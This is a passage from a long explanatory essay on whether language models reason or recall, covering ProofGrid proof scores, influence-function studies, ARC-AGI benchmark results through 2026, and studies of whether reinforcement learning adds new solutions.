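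The basic proof-writing task has 400 problems. A model must write each proof in NDL, a small formal language whose rules fit in the prompt, and a program checks every step. The researchers marked the proofs twice, once strictly and once with a checker that allows slips such as a missing bracket but still rejects steps that don't follow.

| Model | Correct with the lenient checker | Correct with the strict checker |
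|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 60% |
| o3 | 80% | 53% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 10% |

The gap between the columns comes mostly from models that found a sound argument but wrote it incorrectly. In NDL, "P and Q and R" means "P and (Q and R)", so its left part is P. In one otherwise sound proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated "P and Q" as the left part, and the strict checker rejected the proof.

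OpenAI's o4-mini shows that a model's score on a familiar test can be a poor predictor of its performance on an unfamiliar one. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that it reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, slightly above o3. But it scored 23 points below o3 on the basic proof task, even with the lenient checker, and only 6% to o3's 22% on one of the harder proof-writing tasks. Its AIME score may have reflected heavy training on similar problems.

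The claim that ProofGrid measures fluid intelligence goes somewhat too far, however. Logic textbooks teach the methods of proof it uses, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge that NDL closely resembles languages the models have seen in enormous quantities. The basic problems are also small. Three quarters of them involve at most three letters, which allow at most eight combinations of true and false. A high score therefore shows that a model can apply familiar methods in a new notation, which takes more than remembering answers but doesn't require inventing a method.

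Some of the errors resemble those on the riddles. Models often wrote constructions natural in other programming languages but absent from NDL, even though the prompt contained the rules and several examples. The researchers compare this to a person failing to suppress a habit, though they add that even a brilliant logician would make some mistakes when first using a new language.

They also found that models often included a faulty step in a proof but rejected the same step when given it alone. So a model can have the knowledge to catch an error but fail to use it. Even the strongest models did this, and some of the hardest tasks were not solved by any of the 24 models.

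### What the answers draw on

Altered problems reveal a model's reliance on memory only indirectly, through the errors that reliance causes. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead searched the training data for the source of a model's answers. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and asked each one 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

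For each question, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence, an estimate of how much the probability of the model's answer would change if the document had been left out of training. Retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too long, so the method compares the change a document makes to the model's weights during training with the change that would make the answer more probable. It also corrects for how the training penalty responds to changes in the weights.

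Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer to each question. For factual questions, they found it 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, they found it 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger. Yet for 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, the sample did contain steps of the solution, in documents that the method did not rank as highly influential.

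Documents that showed how to do the calculation had more influence. Some questions asked for the slope of the line between two points, such as (2, 3) and (5, 9), where the answer is (9 − 3) / (5 − 2) = 2. One influential document was a short computer program that divides the difference in y-coordinates by the difference in x-coordinates. A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, which suggests that the model had learned something it could apply to different numbers.

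A learned procedure of this kind falls between recall and fresh reasoning. If the coordinates are whole numbers from −10 to 10, there are 21⁴ = 194,481 possible questions, and a model that stored each answer separately would need a table with that many entries. The slope procedure handles all of them except those with a vertical line, where it would divide by zero. But as with the habit of halving a faulty program, a model can apply the procedure without understanding why it works or noticing when it is the wrong one.

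Relying on procedures can explain why newer models do well when only the names and numbers in a problem change, yet often fail on altered riddles. A procedure still works with new numbers, but the usual way of solving the riddle is wrong when there are four fish. The model then has to recognize that its method doesn't fit, and knowing many methods may not help with that.

Ruis and colleagues' evidence is limited. They examined a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it, though the researchers think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. They did not examine the later stages of training, and their models predate the long reinforcement learning runs that became common in 2025.

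There is some doubt about the method too. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested it and two similar methods by training small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. The documents that the methods ranked highly were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the fact or pattern. If the method can miss the source of a fact, it can also miss the source of the answer to a sum, so it is riskier to conclude much from the absence of answers among the top documents. The finding that documents with the right procedure repeatedly ranked highly is more secure.

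### Similar errors in people

Researchers often take a drop in performance on unfamiliar problems as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, draws this conclusion from tests of whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Models do well on examples like those they trained on, but their scores fall quickly on examples from elsewhere. The computer scientist Hector Zenil, in an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), similarly argues that models patch together things they have seen, citing their poor results on more complex versions of the same problems. Zenil's evidence seems weaker, since a person who can multiply two-digit numbers mentally may fail with five-digit numbers even when using a method that works for numbers of any length.

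The inference also requires a comparison with people, which Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) provide in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. They wrote 433 short questions about everyday situations, each with two possible answers, and tested 142 people and 46 models. People were right 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%.

Small changes in content greatly affected people's answers. When told that soup was on the stove and Ali turned on the stove, nearly everyone said the soup would get warmer. When the soup was on the table instead, most people still said warmer, although it should get colder. With coffee on the table, 79% answered correctly, but fewer than 1% did with stew.

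People also sometimes reason differently about near and distant objects. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali, and the same is true of a painting. People were right 64% of the time about distant things such as cities and 58% of the time about nearby things such as paintings, and many models showed a similar difference.

Carelessness doesn't explain most of these errors. In a second group, people who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again later in the session, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers. But some errors may be reasonable guesses about what the question meant. A reader might assume a story wouldn't mention the stove unless it was heating the stew. Random guessing would give 50%, so a score below 1% suggests that almost everyone understood the question in the same unintended way. The same assumption may explain the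 models' errors, since the models were trained on stories people wrote.

Studdiford and Lupyan also examined attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another, in some of the models. Some heads responded mainly to the relation in a question, such as north or south, and others mainly to its content, such as a painting or a mountain. Switching off the content heads made a model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had a smaller effect. The researchers conclude that models resemble people in this kind of reasoning because they match patterns, and that people probably rely heavily on pattern matching too.

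So a drop on altered problems alone doesn't show that a system can't reason, unless we also conclude that people can't reason. As Studdiford and Lupyan point out, someone who makes the mistake about the painting can also reconsider and recognize it. The most accurate models in their study were less like people because they avoided many of these errors. The researchers couldn't examine those models internally, so they don't know whether the models use more abstract reasoning or have simply learned better patterns.

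## How quickly models learn unfamiliar tasks

Altering a well-known problem shows whether a model depends on a memorized answer. A more direct way to look for fluid intelligence is to give the model tasks unlike anything in its training data and see how quickly it works them out. The best-known attempt is the ARC-AGI series of tests. Chollet published the first in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, has since released two more.

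### A puzzle made of coloured grids

A puzzle in the first two versions consists of a few examples, typically three, and a test. Each example pairs an input grid with an output grid, and the same rule turns every input into its output. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to the test input. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Solvers get two attempts (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). An attempt fails if any cell is wrong.

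Suppose the first example has two blue outlines. The large one on the left is a closed box, and the small one on the right has a gap in one side. In the output, the inside of the large box is yellow and everything else is the same. The rule could be to fill the largest shape, the leftmost shape or the closed shape. In the second example, the filled shape is the small one on the right, and the larger one on the left has a gap. Only the closed-shape rule fits both examples. The test input has three closed boxes, so the solver also has to decide that the rule applies to all of them, although no example had more than one.

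A person needs very little knowledge to do this, mainly a sense of what an object is and what "inside" means. Children typically have both before age four. The designers limit the puzzles to such "core knowledge" so that schooling and vocabulary help as little as possible. Every puzzle has a different rule, and ARC Prize keeps the official test puzzles secret.

### Scores on the first two versions

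On the ARC-AGI test, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, but not on the secret ones.

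ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of the first version but used rules with more steps. People spend about five minutes on each puzzle, compared with half a minute in the first version. By May, o3 had scored only about 3%, according to a sceptical forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The best commercial model had reached 37.6% by that December, according to ARC Prize (2025). In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, an ARC Prize figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

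Smaller systems have nearly caught up. ARC Prize runs a yearly competition in which programs must work offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the secret puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A model gets a short prompt telling it that it is playing a game and should try to win.

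A player might press a key, see a small square move, and guess that the square is their piece. If the piece stops at a grey line, grey may mark a wall. If touching a certain shape changes the piece's colour, that may matter on a later level. Levels build on one another, and the first is deliberately easy. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so a green light never means "go". They also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

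The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took on their first try. For each completed level, it is

(human actions / system's actions)²,

with the ratio capped at 1.15. If people typically needed 10 actions, a system that also needs 10 gets 100%. One that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A system that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores

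(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15 ≈ 47%.

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept games that at least two of them finished. The human figure for each level is the median among those who completed it, which excludes people who got stuck. A person who gave up on half the games would score well below 100%.

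Harsh scoring alone doesn't explain how badly models did at launch, when the highest score was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used about five times as many actions as people did, so a level completed just before the cutoff earns about (1/5)² = 4%. A model that finished every level that slowly would have scored about 4% overall, so models that scored below 1% must have failed most levels.

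### From under 1% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster than scores on the earlier versions. ARC Prize now reports two results for some models, one from a standard setup and one from an adapted setup. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, and a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also uses the company's system for preserving the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long histories.

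| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The last row shows the month Faisal reported the results, not the month the model was released. Faisal also reports a slightly higher standard score of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which was the best on that setup in early December.

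ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model, with the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer per level, so the 100% doesn't come from slow trial and error. Models that worked out how a game functions usually went on to play it about as efficiently as people. Before launch, the designers had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even on games they solved.

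ARC Prize also found that Astra kept track of objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand of its own. A plan might be an ordered list of coloured bars to lengthen or shorten. In a separate test where it could also run code, Astra built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat and a model of the guards' patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

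Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game and acting on them is fluid intelligence by this field's definitions. The more that other factors could have raised the scores, the less fluid intelligence the scores demonstrate.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping test puzzles secret stops a model from memorizing them, but the model can still practise on similar ones. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how a developer could set up this practice. A model invents new grid puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. A secret puzzle would then be new in its details but similar to puzzles the model had already practised on.

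They believe that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not the developers intended it. Part of their evidence is that Gemini 3, given only grids of digits, called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours the puzzles' usual display gives them. A model that knew the ten colours but not which digit each stood for would have a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly.

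However, knowing that 3 stands for green doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues think this familiarity helps models but say they can't measure how much.

ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder. Its 25 public games are easier than the secret ones and share few mechanisms with them. The designers also checked that games differed from one another. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. But a company could still build hundreds of games in the same style, and ARC Prize doesn't discuss whether OpenAI did so for Astra. Such practice could teach habits, such as trying every key once at the start, that would help with any game in this format but little else.

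### Memory between moves

The large differences between the two setups led some people to credit the software around the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this view of Astra's 99.9%. ("Harness" is the usual word for such software.)

OpenAI had found the effect in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI writes that it was puzzled by how badly GPT-5.6 Sol did, since the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Letting the model keep its reasoning between moves, and condensing the history when it grew too long, tripled its scores. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard setup, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

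A person playing under the standard setup would forget every thought after each move, except what they had written in a notebook. The forum post about o3 describes a failure that may have a similar cause. A chatbot agreed to think of a word for hangman, said it contained none of the letters A, E, I, O, U and Y, and then revealed that it was "schmaltziness". A model can't store a secret word in its private reasoning if that reasoning disappears between turns.

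So the adapted setup seems the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking. It supplies no information about the games. Some other setups give the model more help. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games and put some of their own knowledge of the games into it. With this setup, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game stayed at 0%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. This brought models from before Astra to about 99% on the public games without changing their weights.

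But better memory can't explain the whole rise. With the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the secret games and 13.3% on the easier public ones, and tripling even the higher score gives only 40%. The best score with that setup rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September, so the models themselves must have improved a great deal at this kind of task.

### Computing power

The first impressive ARC score, o3's 87.5%, cost roughly $346,000 for 100 puzzles, according to Pfister and Jud. They argue that o3 succeeded by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, which ARC's format makes possible. If there are 50 basic operations, such as finding shapes, picking the closed ones and filling them, and a rule combines three, there are 50³ = 125,000 combinations. Before submitting an answer, a computer can try each combination on the examples and keep the one that fits. Most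 problems outside mathematics and programming don't let people test an unlimited number of solutions before choosing one.

Simple search programs can solve some of the puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes one with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Recent models score far higher, so they probably do not solve most of the puzzles by plain search of this kind.

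| System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high computing (2024) | First version | 87.5% | about $3,460 |
| Competition winner (2025) | Second version | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Second version | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a special setup (2025) | Second version | 54% | $31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Second version | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, adapted setup (2026) | Third version | 99.9% | about $342 |

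The setup in the fourth row, from the company Poetiq, has the model repeatedly revise its answer. It raised the score by 23 points and multiplied the cost by 38. Models can also use very different amounts of reasoning on the same puzzle. Chollet and colleagues mention a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

Astra's figure of $342 per game is the cost of the whole run divided by the 55 secret games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished, so Astra cost about nineteen times as much as a person who finished the game. Most of the testers' pay was for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

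More reasoning before each move didn't always increase the total cost. With the adapted setup, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting for $23,457 and 98.6% at the highest for $17,332.

The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the game, not this computing, so a model can consider thousands of moves internally and have only one counted. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much experience a system needs, because thinking longer about the same evidence doesn't give the system more evidence. But Astra's 100% is less impressive if intelligence means doing a lot with limited resources of every kind.

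The cost objection is also getting weaker. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 competition that ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The system tested guesses about each game with short runs of actions and saved both confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The model's weights didn't change during the games. However, the system was built for this test, and Frieder attributes its success to many separate choices in design and training.

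### How Chollet and his critics read the scores

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that reasoning models had some fluid intelligence but could use it only on subjects they had learned enough about in training. They thought human reasoning has no such limit. They expected models to automate tasks in subjects where training data are rich and a program can check the answers, but believed that much more efficient adaptation would require new ideas.

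Chollet has since revised his view of how quickly models are progressing. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he guessed that models would master it in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. Astra took about six months. "I think the speed of progress will surprise a lot of people," he wrote, as quoted by a commenter in *GPT-6 Astra*, an online discussion of the model. ARC Prize's report on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the result meaningful progress but not AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

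Pfister and Jud would say that even this reading overrates the tests, or at least the first two. In every grid puzzle, the solver has to find the simplest rule that fits some examples, so it never has to work out what kind of problem it is facing. Results from very small networks support their point. One with 7 million weights, far fewer than any leading language model has, scored 45% on the first version and 8% on the second after training only on such puzzles. It can do nothing else, so a moderate score on these tests doesn't require general intelligence.

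ARC-AGI-3 addresses part of this criticism, since players have to discover the goal as well as the rules. But *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) raises a more general doubt, pointing out that a person and a model can need the same number of actions without forming the same concepts or revising the same guesses.

Other critics accuse Chollet of moving the goalposts, because ARC Prize releases a harder test each time models master one. Chollet answers that this was always the plan. He said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That standard is consistent, but it makes the first scores on each new version hard to interpret. The designers look for tasks that models do badly, so a score near zero partly reflects how the tasks were chosen. It doesn't show that models would do as badly on a random selection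 of unfamiliar tasks.

The next version, which ARC Prize hopes to launch in early 2027, will have the same problem. Faisal says it will test whether systems can create new ideas. A more useful way to find out whether the progress on ARC-AGI-3 was general would be to have designers invent new kinds of games without first trying them on any model, and then test Astra and its predecessors on them. If Astra's advantage came mostly from practice with ARC-style games, it should shrink on the new ones.

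### How much data children and models need

The games measure how quickly a finished model learns. The model itself took an enormous amount of data to produce. The essay *AI Learning Efficiency*, which is highly critical of AI companies, estimates an upper limit for how much language a child hears by the age of four. At 100 words a minute, 12 hours a day, it comes to

100 × 60 × 12 × 365 × 4 ≈ 105 million words.

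No child hears that much, and the essay suggests the true number is at least ten times lower. Olmo 3's pretraining data contain more than half a million tokens for every word in that lower figure, though tokens are slightly shorter than words.

The BabyLM contest shows that some of this difference comes from how developers choose to train. Its organizers limited entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Some entrants' models still matched GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text, or several billion words.

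But GPT-2 often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, while a ten-year-old can follow a long story and explain it afterwards. The early contests also let entrants train on the same text as many times as they liked, so they needed less data partly because they used more computing. Nobody has yet trained a model close to the leading models of 2026 on only as much text as a child encounters.

A similar gap appears on the grid puzzles when a system has no pretraining. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles and no human text. This took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44% of the public test puzzles in the first version, but only 7% in the second. The two people who tried the first version's original secret puzzles solved 97% and 98%. They had almost no experience with these puzzles, though they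 had decades of experience of the world.

### What evolution contributes

Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped the human brain, so a newborn doesn't start from random weights. Defenders of language models can reasonably say that evolution did part of the child's learning in advance. On this view, pretraining has to replace both evolution and childhood, so it's unfair to compare its trillions of tokens with childhood alone.

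*AI Learning Efficiency* replies that the genome is too small to hold much advance learning. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so each carries two bits. The total is roughly 700 megabytes, which has to specify the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. A small language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 12 gigabytes. The genome also can't contain English or Mandarin, since a baby learns whichever language it hears.

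The size of the genome makes it very unlikely that people inherit anything like a trained model's store of facts and methods. They could still inherit a very good way of learning, which could take up little space, just as the program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the weights it produces. *AI Learning Efficiency* itself concludes that people probably inherit an ability to learn.

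If so, the reply from evolution helps Benson-Tilsen more than his opponents, because it means children manage with so few words by using a better learning method than the one developers use for pretraining. Evolution took a long time to find that method, but that doesn't make it any less efficient now that people have it.

His opponents can answer that pretraining, too, may produce a good way of learning that the finished model then uses. The best evidence for this so far is that Astra worked out most games in fewer actions than people needed. But a model's weights can also store a vast amount of skill, including any gained from practice on similar games, while a genome can store hardly any. So even when Astra and a person learn a game equally fast, Astra may be relying much more on skill it already had.

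## Whether reinforcement learning takes models beyond human examples

When developers let a model attempt a problem many times and reinforce the attempts that pass a check, the model may succeed with a method that no person wrote down. The more of their ability models gain this way, the less of it Benson-Tilsen can explain by pointing to human data. But reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so it may only increase how often the model uses methods it had already copied.

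### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its successors did not use them. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules of Go and began by playing at random. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Later that year, AlphaZero learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in much the same way.

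A program can reach superhuman skill without human examples, at least in games. Several features of Go make this possible. The rules fit in a short program, so a computer can simulate millions of games exactly. Every finished game has a winner, so even two players who move at random give the program a win to learn from. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the program, which keeps the games from becoming too easy or too hard.

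An untrained network could not learn mathematics through reinforcement learning alone. If it picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of writing a particular 100-token solution would be about 1 in 10^470. Even with billions of acceptable solutions, it would never find one to reinforce, so developers start by training on human text.

Faro, Bogunovic and Ramesh (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, point out that a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so a fixed set of mathematics problems becomes less useful as the model improves. They used programs to keep generating such problems during training, and their models improved more than models trained on fixed sets. This restores one advantage of self-play, where the difficulty rises as the model improves, but only for tasks where a program can write the problems and check the answers.

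### Three ceilings

In his dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski said that pretraining is limited by what people can write, human feedback by what they can recognize as good, and verifiable rewards by what a program can check. People can often recognize better work than they can produce. For example, many who couldn't write a good limerick can pick the better of two. A program can sometimes check what people can't judge. If it measures the length of delivery routes and rewards shorter ones, a model could learn to find shorter routes than any planner had found or could have picked out by eye.

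Demski expects actual training to fall short of the ceilings. Raters often work quickly, and the reward model only partly learns to copy their judgement. Automatic checking directly improves performance only on tasks that have a check, and Demski assumes that some of the reasoning habits it rewards are useful elsewhere. Researchers have to find out by experiment how close a given model gets to the ceilings.

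### What repeated attempts can measure

Most of these experiments use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 tries. In the following invented example, training makes a model much more accurate but reduces the number of problems it can solve in 256 tries.

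| Problem | Success per attempt, before | Success per attempt, after | Pass@256, before | Pass@256, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 5% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 2% | 0.01% | 99.4% | 2.5% |
| D | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Average | 9.3% | 37.5% | 74.9% | 50.6% |

The trained model is four times as accurate as the original, and most users would prefer it. But the original could already solve A and B given several attempts, the trained model has nearly lost the ability to solve C, and neither can solve D. If reinforcement learning had taught the model something new, we would expect pass@256 to rise on problems like D.

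### Whether training adds solutions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. Most of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the largest original model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

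The researchers also read the original models' working to check whether their correct answers were just lucky guesses. For 24 of the 25 school problems that one model usually got wrong but occasionally solved, at least one correct answer had valid working. Unlike reinforcement learning, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions improved its results at every number of attempts. So small models like these could learn new methods, but ordinary reinforcement learning didn't find them.

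Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in the same year by training for longer. Their method, ProRL, started from a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to imitate the reasoning of a much larger one, and included measures to keep the model exploring. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the team reported lasting gains in what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but plateaus on others.

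In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) then gave the ProRL models and their starting model thousands of attempts per question. The group includes four of ProRL's developers.

| Test | Attempts | Starting model | After ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
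| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

Across 3,404 questions, a later version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Thirty-nine of the 48 were outside mathematics, which somewhat supports the view that reinforcement learning adds more in subjects where the starting model had less training.

The AIME row is weak evidence, however. Every answer in that competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would include the right one more than 99.9% of the time. A model that makes many different mistakes therefore has an advantage over one that repeats the same one. Programming tests are more reliable because a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass them, and Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there.

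A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights and tracked the problems that it couldn't initially solve in 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They attribute this to the usual way of training, which is mostly on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can make the model's answers less varied.

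Their figures suggest that much of this training is wasted. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers concentrated the training on problems the model was failing, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30. On the other three tests, the result was within half a percentage point of the original model's. The usual training methods seem to cause much of the narrowing, but avoiding it did little to expand the range of problems the model could solve.

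### New methods from old steps

Making existing skills more reliable can also let a model solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes this to a "multiplicative barrier", since the chance of completing a solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a proof takes 40 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 1.6 million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed about 13% of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

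Reinforcement learning can also combine steps into methods that the model was never shown. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) demonstrated this with a small network trained from scratch on made-up rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". Applying both turns "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". The researchers gave the network problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed, and rewarded it only for the right final answer.

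The network learned to take shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step, and to reuse them on other problems. On the two hardest levels, the original network solved none of the 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Training the network to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well, because the network also copied any invalid steps in them. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

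The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, which had to simplify logical circuits written in unfamiliar symbols. It learned to apply one shortcut correctly on seven of nine circuits, although nobody had demonstrated that shortcut or set training problems that required it. The human data can't fully explain such a method, even if it explains the steps. But these shortcuts combined a few known steps in a very small domain, which is far from inventing a mathematical concept. The rewriting network also failed to develop many shortcuts when its pretraining contained the individual steps but few chains of them.

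Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, explains the conflicting results by differences in the starting model. If a model already finds complete solutions fairly often, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If the model knows the steps but rarely combines them correctly, reinforcement learning can teach it the combination, provided it succeeds often enough to earn some rewards. If the model lacks some of the steps, it usually has to learn them in another way. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could perform every step reliably but still didn't improve, because they never found a complete solution during training. A modest amount of training on worked examples of combining the steps fixed this.

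A few examples can help with real mathematics too. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of their ability, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and did this three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone. This suggests that practice can build a lot on very few examples, but it isn't evidence that trial and error is enough by itself, since the solutions came from a teacher.

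### Tasks with many actions

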